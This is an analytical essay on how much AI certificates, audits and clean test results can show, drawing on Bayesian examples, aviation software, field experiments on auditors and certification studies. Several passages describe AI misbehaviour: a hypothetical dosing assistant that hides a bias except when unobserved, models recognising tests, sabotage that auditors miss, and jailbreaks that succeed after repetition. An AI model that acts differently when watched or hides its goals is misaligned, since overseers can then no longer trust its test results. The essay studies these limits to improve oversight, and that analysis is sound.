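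Inconclusive evidence can still be useful, and how useful it is can be calculated with Bayes' rule. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose 100 suppliers apply for a certificate. Eighty are sound, meaning that they really do manage their AI risks well, and 20 are unsound. The certifier passes 95% of the sound suppliers, which is 76, and 70% of the unsound ones, which is 14. It therefore issues 90 certificates, 76 of them to sound suppliers:

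P(sound | certified) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70) ≈ 0.84

Seeing the certificate should raise a buyer's confidence that a given supplier is sound from 80% to about 84%, a very small increase for an audit that may have taken weeks.

Now suppose a stricter certifier passes only 10% of the unsound suppliers, which is two. It issues 78 certificates, 76 of them to sound suppliers, the same number as before, and the buyer's confidence rises to about 97%. If the lenient certifier had instead passed every sound supplier, confidence would have risen only from 84% to 85%. The value of the certificate therefore depends mostly on how often unsound applicants fail.

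A longer control catalogue helps only if it makes unsound applicants fail more often. If each control had an independent 1% chance of exposing an unsound applicant, 68% of such applicants would pass 38 controls, but only 9% would pass 243, the number in the AI Controls Matrix. But the controls are not independent, because an applicant that can write a convincing policy for one control can probably write one for the next, so the last hundred controls might expose almost nobody. A buyer would learn more by asking the certifier how many applicants fail, and why, than by counting controls.

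The example treats soundness as fixed, which is unfair to certifiers because some unsound applicants may become sound by correcting a major nonconformity and then pass. It also assumes that weak suppliers are no more eager to apply than strong ones, which is generous to certifiers.

A sound supplier can still release an unsafe model. Suppose 90% of sound suppliers and 60% of unsound ones have a safe model. Before seeing a certificate, the buyer should be 84% confident that the model is safe. The lenient certificate raises this to about 85%, and the strict one to about 89%. No certificate of this kind could raise it above 90%, however good the auditor, because only 90% of sound suppliers have a safe model. To be more confident than that, the buyer needs evidence about the model itself.

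### What a clean test can show

The obvious way to get that evidence is to test the model many times and count the failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

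Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. The rule works well for *n* above 30. Nazeri and colleagues apply an exact version to language models. This version gives about 3.7/*n* because it splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit.

If the dosing firm runs 3,000 trials without a wrong dose, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. If doctors across many hospitals use the assistant ten million times a day, the test result is consistent with up to 10,000 wrong doses a day.

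To show that the rate is below one in a million, the firm would need about three million trials without a failure, and a rate of one in a million would still allow ten wrong doses a day. If one trial fails, the upper limit becomes about 4.7/*n*, so the firm would need about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim.

The 10,000 figure is an upper limit, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that choosing 95% limits to be conservative can backfire when people use them in further calculations. The real number of wrong doses might be zero, but 3,000 clean trials are too few to distinguish zero from several thousand.

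AI developers report results of this kind. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite an evaluation that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs, and a reported rate of 0.0% in the system card (the developer's published safety report) for GPT-6 Astra. They write that "zero is not a rate", and by the 3/*n* rule, 2,800 clean runs put the upper limit on the misgrading rate at about one in 930.

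### Why the real limit is usually worse

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the same mix of cases the system will handle in use, but neither assumption is reliable for a language model.

Failures tend to cluster on particular questions. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), researchers ran each prompt three times on each model. They saw no failures for 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs, while several prompts failed all three times. Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that all 34 models tested got the riskiest question wrong, 33 of them with a high-risk error.

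If the firm's 3,000 trials consist of 100 prescriptions repeated 30 times each, it has learned about only 100 prescriptions, because the repeats mostly confirm what the first runs showed. The upper limit on the share of prescriptions that cause trouble is then about 3%, thirty times the headline figure of one in 1,000.

The formula fails more badly against attackers, because they do not pick inputs at random. An attacker looks for a phrasing that makes the system fail, reuses it and perhaps publishes it. A failure that would come up once in a billion ordinary conversations can then happen every time someone uses that phrasing. Even an unskilled attacker can keep trying. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly reports that some jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's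 safeguards) look ineffective but work after enough repetition.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this limit long before language models existed. Regulators wanted the critical systems of civil airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and two papers published in 1993 examined whether anyone could show that software met that target.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

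They also examined a popular workaround, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. If the versions fail independently, the combined failure rate is tiny. But when researchers tested 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers apparently make errors on the same difficult cases, much as the 34 clinical models did.

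Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result in a different way. For someone with no prior opinion about a program's reliability, 1,000 hours without failure imply a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To have the same confidence in a billion hours of failure-free operation, that person would need to have observed a billion hours without failure. An engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours has to believe that more or less from the start.

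Evidence of a good process could in principle supply this prior belief, which is probably the best statistical argument for process certificates. But Littlewood and Strigini expected a good process and failure-free tests together to be only somewhat better evidence than either alone, not dramatically better, because a track record of about ten products can prove little.

Aviation regulators accepted good practice and documentation instead of a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini summarized this policy by writing that, since nobody could prove the very low failure probability, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they complained that users of IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, still had not agreed on what following its practices showed about a system's reliability.

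They did not think measurement was hopeless, though, and denied having set any fixed numerical limit. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce risk.

Language models are easier to test than flight controls in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and faster than real time. Three million trials is a lot, but running them would not take 114 years. The difficulty is then checking three million answers. A person or program has to decide whether each dose was right, and a checker that misses certain errors will give a faulty model a clean result. Littlewood and Strigini noted the same shift in 2011, after cheap simulation had made long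 tests feasible and engineers worried instead about whether they could trust the test equipment.

Some methods can also estimate the rate of rare failures from fewer checked outputs. Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after training meant to suppress a failure. They then shift the model's word probabilities in the opposite direction to the change made by training until the failure becomes common, count it there, and extrapolate to the rate in the trained model. With about 1,000 checked outputs, they could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

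This is much more efficient, but it requires both versions of the model and the probabilities they assign to each word. Developers have these, as does anyone studying a model with public weights, but an auditor sampling test reports does not. The method also estimates only failures that someone has already defined.

### Hidden properties

All the tests so far assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), a position paper from May, concentrates on the claims for which this assumption matters most. Laws and policies increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or will not deceive its overseers. Both are claims that something is absent inside the model.

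Suppose a dosing assistant favours one manufacturer's drugs, but only when it judges that nobody is checking. During the test it gives the same answers as an honest assistant, so nobody can tell the two apart from the test record. In terms of the Bayesian example, the bad model passes as often as the good one, so a pass should not change anyone's confidence, whether the test has 3,000 trials or three million.

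Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence does not support inferring the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They object that people treat such claims as better supported than they are.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate certifies that a management system meets a standard. That claim is reasonably reliable because a second auditor with the same access could check it. The certificate is less reliable when a buyer reads it as a claim that the model has no hidden objectives, because the auditor looked at records of behavioural tests, and those records cannot prove more than the tests did.

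The argument has limits, some of which Seth and Sankarapu set out themselves. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to put bounds on bias or robustness and to show that a capability is present. If a model writes one working computer virus, for example, that shows it can write them. To measure bias in software that ranks job applicants, a tester can submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Tests can also measure most of what a hospital wants to know about ordinary dosing errors, because an assistant that confuses milligrams with micrograms has no reason to hide it.

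Whether the word "cannot" in the title is justified also depends on how well the model hides its objective. If the biased assistant revealed its bias in 20% of tests, independently, it would have only about a 1% chance of passing twenty tests undetected, so behavioural testing would work rather well. Such testing fails when the model can reliably recognise tests, and experiments have found that some models recognise at least some of them. The argument is therefore strongest for the most capable models and much weaker for simple ones. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

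Seth and Sankarapu recommend examining a model's internal activity. A linear probe, for example, is a simple classifier that uses this activity to try to detect something such as deception. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, the probe would raise about a hundred false alarms for each deceptive answer. They also take seriously the objection that such evidence might be just as fragile as behavioural tests, since a probe can give consistent results without having found the part of the model that matters. They would therefore require three different kinds of internal evidence to agree. If that fails, they think governments should ask developers for narrower claims.

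Another objection is that aviation and medicine manage with tests and structured safety arguments. Seth and Sankarapu reply that physics and chemistry limit how those products can fail. This answer works well for a wing or a drug, but less well for flight software, which can fail abruptly on one unusual combination of inputs. Regulators relied on process evidence for flight software because they had nothing better. In an appendix, Seth and Sankarapu concede that many AI rules may be deliberately designed to require process accountability for the same reason. They do not want to dismantle those rules, and object only when a law's wording promises more than the process can deliver.

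### The case for auditing the whole organisation

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that buyers should consider audits of companies as well as tests of models, because some of the most serious risks do not show up in a test of any single model. They want auditors to treat the company as a whole as the most important level of analysis.

A developer may use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it, perhaps with access to tools and data that no customer's version has. Tests of the public product are irrelevant to any harm that model causes. They also don't reveal weak information security. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run it without the filters and monitoring that performed well in testing. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets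 stolen.

Tests also don't reveal a company's bad decisions. Two companies might get the same worrying result, and one might delay its release while the other presses its safety team to sign off in time for the launch. To tell them apart, someone has to read the decision records and talk to the staff, which is much closer to a management system auditor's work than to a red team's.

Brundage and colleagues call the underlying mistake an "abstraction error", which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part. An auditor might examine the company's best-behaved product and miss a riskier one built for a single customer. A model might refuse a harmful request in a chat window but help with it in pieces when working as an agent over many steps. Engineers might relax a filter after the audit, so the system in use no longer matches the one the auditor saw. In each case the auditor's finding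 is correct but gives a misleading picture of the company.

The argument about what needs auditing is convincing, although several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and two work for AIUC, which gives them an interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would test models as well as examine the company, with deep access to non-public information. They do not defend certificates as they exist now, and they warn against letting audits become a "checkbox exercise". They grade audits by how much confidence each can support, and expect the less intensive ones to catch honest errors more reliably than deliberate deception.

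The argument also does not apply to a certificate with a narrow scope. Anthropic's and OpenAI's certificates cover model development, so an auditor would at least have grounds to ask how staff use a model before its release. Google's list of covered services omits Google DeepMind, so an auditor working from that list might never have a reason to ask what the lab does with an unreleased model.

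## Field experiments on auditors and inspectors

Economists have run field experiments on factory auditors and workplace inspectors, but none on auditors of AI companies. The factories chose and paid their auditors, as AI companies choose and pay their certifiers. The experiments show how that arrangement affects what auditors report, and whether outside checks make companies behave more safely. They show much less about whether an honest AI auditor could find out what a buyer wants to know.

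### The audit market in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, which they report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Ordinarily, each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

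The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Auditors were apparently skipping some measurements and making up the results.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

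- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

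Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors of those plants did not know this might happen, so the researchers could compare the reported pollution with the actual pollution.

### What the auditors reported

The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old rules reported 93% of plants as within the limit and 73% as in a narrow band just below it, where an invented reading would pass without looking suspiciously low. In the repeat readings, only 19% of plants were in that band and 59% were over the limit.

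The pattern held for the other pollutants. Each plant had several readings, and under the old rules auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 81%, to about 5%.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the repeat visits | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
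| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

The last row follows from the others if auditors never reported a reading within the limit as being over it. Under the old rules, a report that a pollutant was within the limit should have raised a regulator's confidence that it was only from 56% to 66%. Under those rules, auditors passed about 65% of the readings that should have failed, compared with about 14% under the new rules. The earlier example of Bayes' rule, in which the lenient and strict certifiers passed 70% and 10% of unsound suppliers, was therefore plausible.

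The improvement came from the same firms reporting differently, not from finding more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Over the whole experiment, a given firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules.

It is harder to tell which of the four changes caused the improvement, because the researchers introduced them as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so the evidence for the bonus is weaker than the evidence for the package. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could accept higher pay and still misreport if nobody checked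 their work, and checks would have little effect if a reputation for leniency still won auditors their next contract.

### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

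The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. The average also depends heavily on a few plants with extreme readings. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the effect, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

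The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They followed the plants for only two years, and they warn that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

In Gujarat, honest reports reduced pollution mainly where a powerful regulator was likely to act on them. An AI certifier can refuse a certificate, but it cannot cut off a company's electricity or stop it from selling a model. Making AI audits more honest might therefore change companies' behaviour less than the Gujarat result suggests, unless large customers or regulators act on the findings.

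### Workplace inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected ones of similar size in the same industry and region.

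The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often find incomplete logs and order firms to keep better ones. An inspection can then seem to cause injuries when it has only led firms to record more of them. Anyone studying AI audits would have the same problem, since a company that improves its incident reporting after an audit will look more dangerous in its own records.

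Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, and the data are also compatible with falls as small as 2% for injuries and 8% for their cost. Levine (2012) told Congress that the improvement seemed to last at least five years.

The researchers also checked whether the inspections harmed the firms' business, and found no significant change in employment, payroll, sales, credit ratings or survival. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. The evidence on jobs is fairly strong, because the data rule out a fall in employment of more than about half a percent. The evidence on sales is much weaker, because the data are compatible with a fall of 8%.

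The Department of Labor's review classes the study as nonexperimental and rates its evidence as moderate, although Levine called the design a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. The review classes it this way because the researchers had to build the comparison group by matching. Cal/OSHA chose firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from. The review still accepts that inspections caused at least part of the improvement.

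The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a proper lottery to choose workplaces for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces. Those drawn for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). But some of the workplaces drawn were never inspected, and some of the others were inspected later, which dilutes the difference. The published analysis, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. It also finds that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most.

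Together, these studies make it quite likely that outside inspection can reduce harm. But they concern inspectors who enforce the law, and Levine told Congress that the California study did not cover consultations or voluntary programmes. AI companies seek certification voluntarily, and the auditors cannot fine them.

### Measuring pollution and measuring an AI system

The Gujarat reform depended on a quantity that two people could measure separately. The auditor and the college staff sampled the same chimney with the same equipment and procedures, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence that something had gone wrong with the audit. The law also set a limit to compare the result with.

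Some claims about AI can be checked in the same way. If the dosing firm's records show two wrong doses in 10,000 tests, a second tester could run the same tests on the same version of the assistant. If that tester found 300 wrong doses, the difference would be hard to explain as an honest mistake. Repeating a random sample of tests would catch invented results, and an auditor could earn a bonus for accuracy.

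Rewarding auditors for accuracy would be much harder for the main conclusion of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, that the firm's management system meets the standard. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a risk assessment is adequate, and there is no instrument to settle it. A bonus for accuracy would then mostly reward agreeing with whoever does the second audit. Repeating a test also fails if a model recognises tests and behaves well in them, because both testers would get the same wrong answer. The problem was milder in Gujarat, where plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run their filters harder on the day, but an unannounced visit could reveal this.

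Better incentives are also of limited use if auditors cannot find the problem. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 people carried out 104 audits of AI safety research and did not do significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged work from honest work. The experiment did not vary how the auditors were chosen or paid.

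As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a trial that varies this for auditors of AI companies. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried an assurance procedure on two real systems, a document-tagging tool and a tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They say that they did not test whether a better process causes better outcomes, and that doing so would take long studies across several fields.

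### Who should choose and pay the auditor

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | ISO/IEC 42001 certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The company |
| Protection against cheap, hasty audits | Very little | A flat fee that covers the work | Minimum audit times under ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, with very little oversight in practice | Colleges, by repeating 20% of readings unannounced | An accreditation body, by yearly review and by watching an audit |

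AI certificates resemble the old Gujarat system in the first two rows. Duflo and colleagues believe the conflict of interest exists in all markets for outside audits, and one of their examples is ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. The allegations against Delve, a compliance startup, have raised similar worries about security reports.

We can't assume, though, that 29% of AI audits are also false, because AI certifiers are more closely supervised than the Gujarat auditors were, and the better known ones have a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors may have better reasons to be honest in a market with few of them, but add that this has not been enough in American finance. One weakness of the supervision is that an auditor behaves well when someone from the accreditation body is in the room, whereas the Gujarat auditors never knew which readings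 the colleges would repeat.

Brundage and colleagues discuss several other ways to pay for audits of the leading AI developers. The money could come from insurers, business customers in high-stakes sectors, an industry-wide levy, or a common fund run by a regulator. They think insurers and regulators deserve the most attention, because both want an accurate picture of the risk. They find little evidence on which model works best and recommend none of them yet, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. The regulator's fund is closest to what worked in Gujarat, which combined a common fund with random assignment and repeat checks.

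Changing who pays assessors would not by itself remove their conflict of interest. Assessors need a developer's cooperation to examine unreleased models, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so even an assessor funded by charity may soften its findings to keep its access. The Gujarat plants could not refuse the auditors randomly assigned to them, but random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI. Only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced systems, and learning how a large developer works takes time. For complex cases like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

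Weaker remedies are easier to adopt. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit firms avoid depending on one client for much of their income, and that staff wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that reports on AI evaluations disclose how the auditors were paid and whether they had any incentive to find flaws. Disclosure lets a buyer give less weight to a report from an auditor with a strong incentive to please its client, but it doesn't remove that incentive.

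AI systems could also do some of the work, and they might resist pressure better than people do. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, had nine language models estimate figures in the accounts of a fictional manufacturer. The client's finance chief then asked for a lower estimate without offering any evidence, and the models complied in only 2 of 371 trials. When the finance chief also hinted at a job for the human auditor, the models referred the matter to someone senior in 611 of 742 trials. In earlier experiments, human auditors had yielded to pressure from clients.

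The pressure in Wang's experiment was mild, however, and two of the models gave in far more readily to the partner in charge of the audit than to the client. When the partner asked for a lower figure, again without evidence, these models lowered it in 81 of 86 trials. Partners want to keep their clients, so a client who cannot persuade the model could try the partner instead.

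## Comparisons of certified and uncertified organisations

A certificate could be useful to a buyer even if the audit behind it proves little, as long as certified organisations do better than uncertified ones. Researchers can check this by counting injuries, breaches or errors in both groups. They can find a difference fairly easily, but it is much harder to work out what caused it.

Suppose certified dosing assistants make 20% fewer dangerous errors than uncertified ones. This may be a selection effect. Careful suppliers may have been the ones that applied, since a firm that already tests its doses has little extra work to do. Or it may be a treatment effect, where the audit pushed suppliers to start testing. Selection can also leave certified suppliers worse than the rest, which economists call adverse selection. Suppliers with a poor reputation need a certificate most, so they may be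 the keenest to get one, and they will pass if the audit is easy.

The hospital only wants to pick a good supplier, so selection helps it as much as treatment does. A government considering whether to make the certificate compulsory should care only about treatment, because careful suppliers can no longer be identified by the certificate once every supplier has to hold it.

### Injuries at workplaces with a safety certificate

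The closest test of a management standard is of OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires an organisation to run certain processes but sets no limit on harm, so a factory with a bad accident record can be certified.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined records from some of the world's largest certifiers with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995 to 2016. According to LRQA's *The Future in Focus* (2022), a certifier's podcast about an earlier version of the study, ten certifiers supplied the names, addresses and dates of just over 1,300 American certifications. The Bureau surveys nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and private employers who receive the survey must answer it. The analysis included roughly 300 certified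 sites, according to BSI's *Prioritizing people*, presumably because many others had too few survey answers to be useful.

The researchers found that workplaces that later got certified already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so selection favoured safer workplaces. In the earlier version of the study, each additional injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds of getting certified in the next two years, and each case that led to lost working time with 36% lower odds.

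To estimate the effect of certification, the study paired each certified workplace with an uncertified one that had looked about equally likely to seek a certificate, then compared the changes in the two groups. If injuries fell from ten to seven a year at a certified site and from ten to nine at its partner, the estimated effect would be a fall of two, because a fall of one would probably have happened anyway. By this estimate, certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. For the most severe injuries, the estimate in the earlier version was too imprecise to be much use.

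This is good evidence by the standards of the field, but matching only accounts for differences recorded in the data. A site might hire a determined new safety manager who cuts injuries and applies for a certificate in the same year, while the site it is matched with has no such manager. The injury figures also come from employers. The real improvement will be larger than 20% if certified sites start keeping better records, as the inspected firms in California probably did, and smaller if they become reluctant to record injuries that might embarrass them at the next audit.

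BSI, which sells certification, writes that the research "was able to conclusively prove" that such a standard benefits an organisation. The researchers more cautiously called their result "promising evidence" that the newer ISO 45001 will also identify safer workplaces.

A Danish study from the same year, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), came to a different conclusion. It compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar uncertified ones. The certified group's risk of severe accidents was 14% lower two years before certification and 15% lower three years after it, which is practically no change. It also found no fall in reportable accidents overall.

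The early gap could be due to selection, or workplaces may have improved while preparing for the audit. In the second case, seeking certification would have caused some of the improvement, but a comparison that starts only two years before certification would miss it. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals of the Danish estimates also suggests that severe accidents could have fallen by up to about 17% after certification without the drop showing clearly in the results. The American estimate for severe accidents was imprecise too, so the two studies may not disagree much on those, although they do disagree on accidents in general.

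| | United States | Denmark | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified workplaces or firms | Roughly 300 | 805 | 1,898 |
| Comparison group | One matched partner each | 12,297 matched workplaces | 3,249 other firms |
| Before certification | Fewer injuries | 14% lower risk of severe accidents | Not measured |
| Change after certification | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses | No clear change | Not measured |

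*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) compares accident rates at certified and uncertified Spanish firms. Certified firms had fewer minor accidents (54 per 1,000 employees against 62) and fewer serious ones (0.8 against 1.3), but neither difference was statistically significant. Their death rate was almost thirteen times as high, and that difference was significant. This doesn't show that certification causes deaths, because certification was more common in industries with worse accident records, and the raw averages mix building sites with offices. A fair comparison would match certified firms with similar uncertified ones.

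*Enhancing OSH Performance*, a study of ISO 45001 with data on 100 organisations, reports lower injury rates and fewer deaths at the certified ones. Such a comparison is hard to interpret for the same reason, although here the bias could easily favour the certificate.

Certificate holders also vary in ways that averages don't show. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Thorsen, Hasle and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces and found a small group of certified ones that were strong on process but weak on prevention. A buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether a supplier belongs to that group.

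These studies make it fairly likely that certified workplaces are safer than similar uncertified ones, at least in the United States and Denmark. It is still unclear whether certification causes the difference. The studies are probably the best outcome evidence in favour of process certificates, because they show that certification can be a sign of good performance even when the standard sets no performance threshold.

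AI certificates may not have the same effect, though. A management system reduces harm mostly by making an organisation notice and fix its problems. A factory's managers learn of a worker's broken arm the same day, but the supplier of a dosing assistant may never find out that a patient got the wrong dose. Even a 20% reduction, as in the American result, would not give the hospital the assurance it wanted. If uncertified assistants suggested a dangerous overdose once in 1,000 times, certified ones would still do so once in 1,250 times, far above the hospital's limit of one in 100,000.

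### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

In the 2000s, TRUSTe was the best-known organisation certifying websites for privacy. Approved sites could display its seal. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman assessed more than 500,000 popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a service whose robots checked downloads for spyware and typed single-use email addresses into forms to see whether spam arrived. By this measure, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, so the share among uncertified sites must have been below 2.7%.

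The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites. He checked this because shops and other complicated businesses, which have more opportunities to misbehave than simpler sites, might have been more common among certified sites. He blames lax certification. If checks are superficial, a dishonest site can get the seal with little effort and gain a lot from it. BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, had better results.

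Edelman disclosed that he sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, the company whose data he relied on. TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first.

The 12% rejection rate is a weaker defence of TRUSTe than it appears. If 100 sites applied and all 12 of the rejected ones were untrustworthy, roughly 17 of the applicants were untrustworthy, because about five of the 88 certified sites were too. TRUSTe's checks would then have been useful, but the pool of applicants would have been very bad. If TRUSTe rejected sites more or less at random, the pool was better but the checks were useless. In both cases, visitors were wrong to take the seal as a good sign.

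TRUSTe's point about changes is stronger, because it suggests that some of the certified sites might have been worse without the certification process. But the changes concerned TRUSTe's own standard, which dealt with informed choice about the use of personal information, while Edelman measured spam and spyware. A site could in principle explain its data practices properly and still send its visitors spam.

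The workplace and website results are opposite, and a plausible reason is that one certificate is harder to get than the other. A dangerous factory has to do a lot of work to run a real safety management system, whereas a spammer could apparently get a seal fairly easily. Adverse selection should therefore be a bigger worry for AI certificates that companies can get quickly or whose scope they can choose to suit themselves.

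### Vulnerabilities in certified products

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. An accredited laboratory evaluates the product, and a national authority reviews the work and issues the certificate. The evaluation can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Much of it covers how the developer built the product, on the assumption that a correct process will usually produce a secure product.

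For *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) wrote software that collected the public documents for all Common Criteria certificates and matched the certified products to the US government's National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known security flaws. They found at least one known vulnerability in the products covered by 88 of 1,631 active certificates (5.4%) and 274 of 3,725 archived certificates (7.4%).

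About 59% of these vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The other 41% were already public, although the certified version may have included a patch. The researchers checked a sample of the software's matches by hand and found that 89% were correct. They regard their totals as a lower bound, because many flaws never get into the database. Smartcard makers rarely use the database, so the researchers excluded smartcards from the rest of their analysis.

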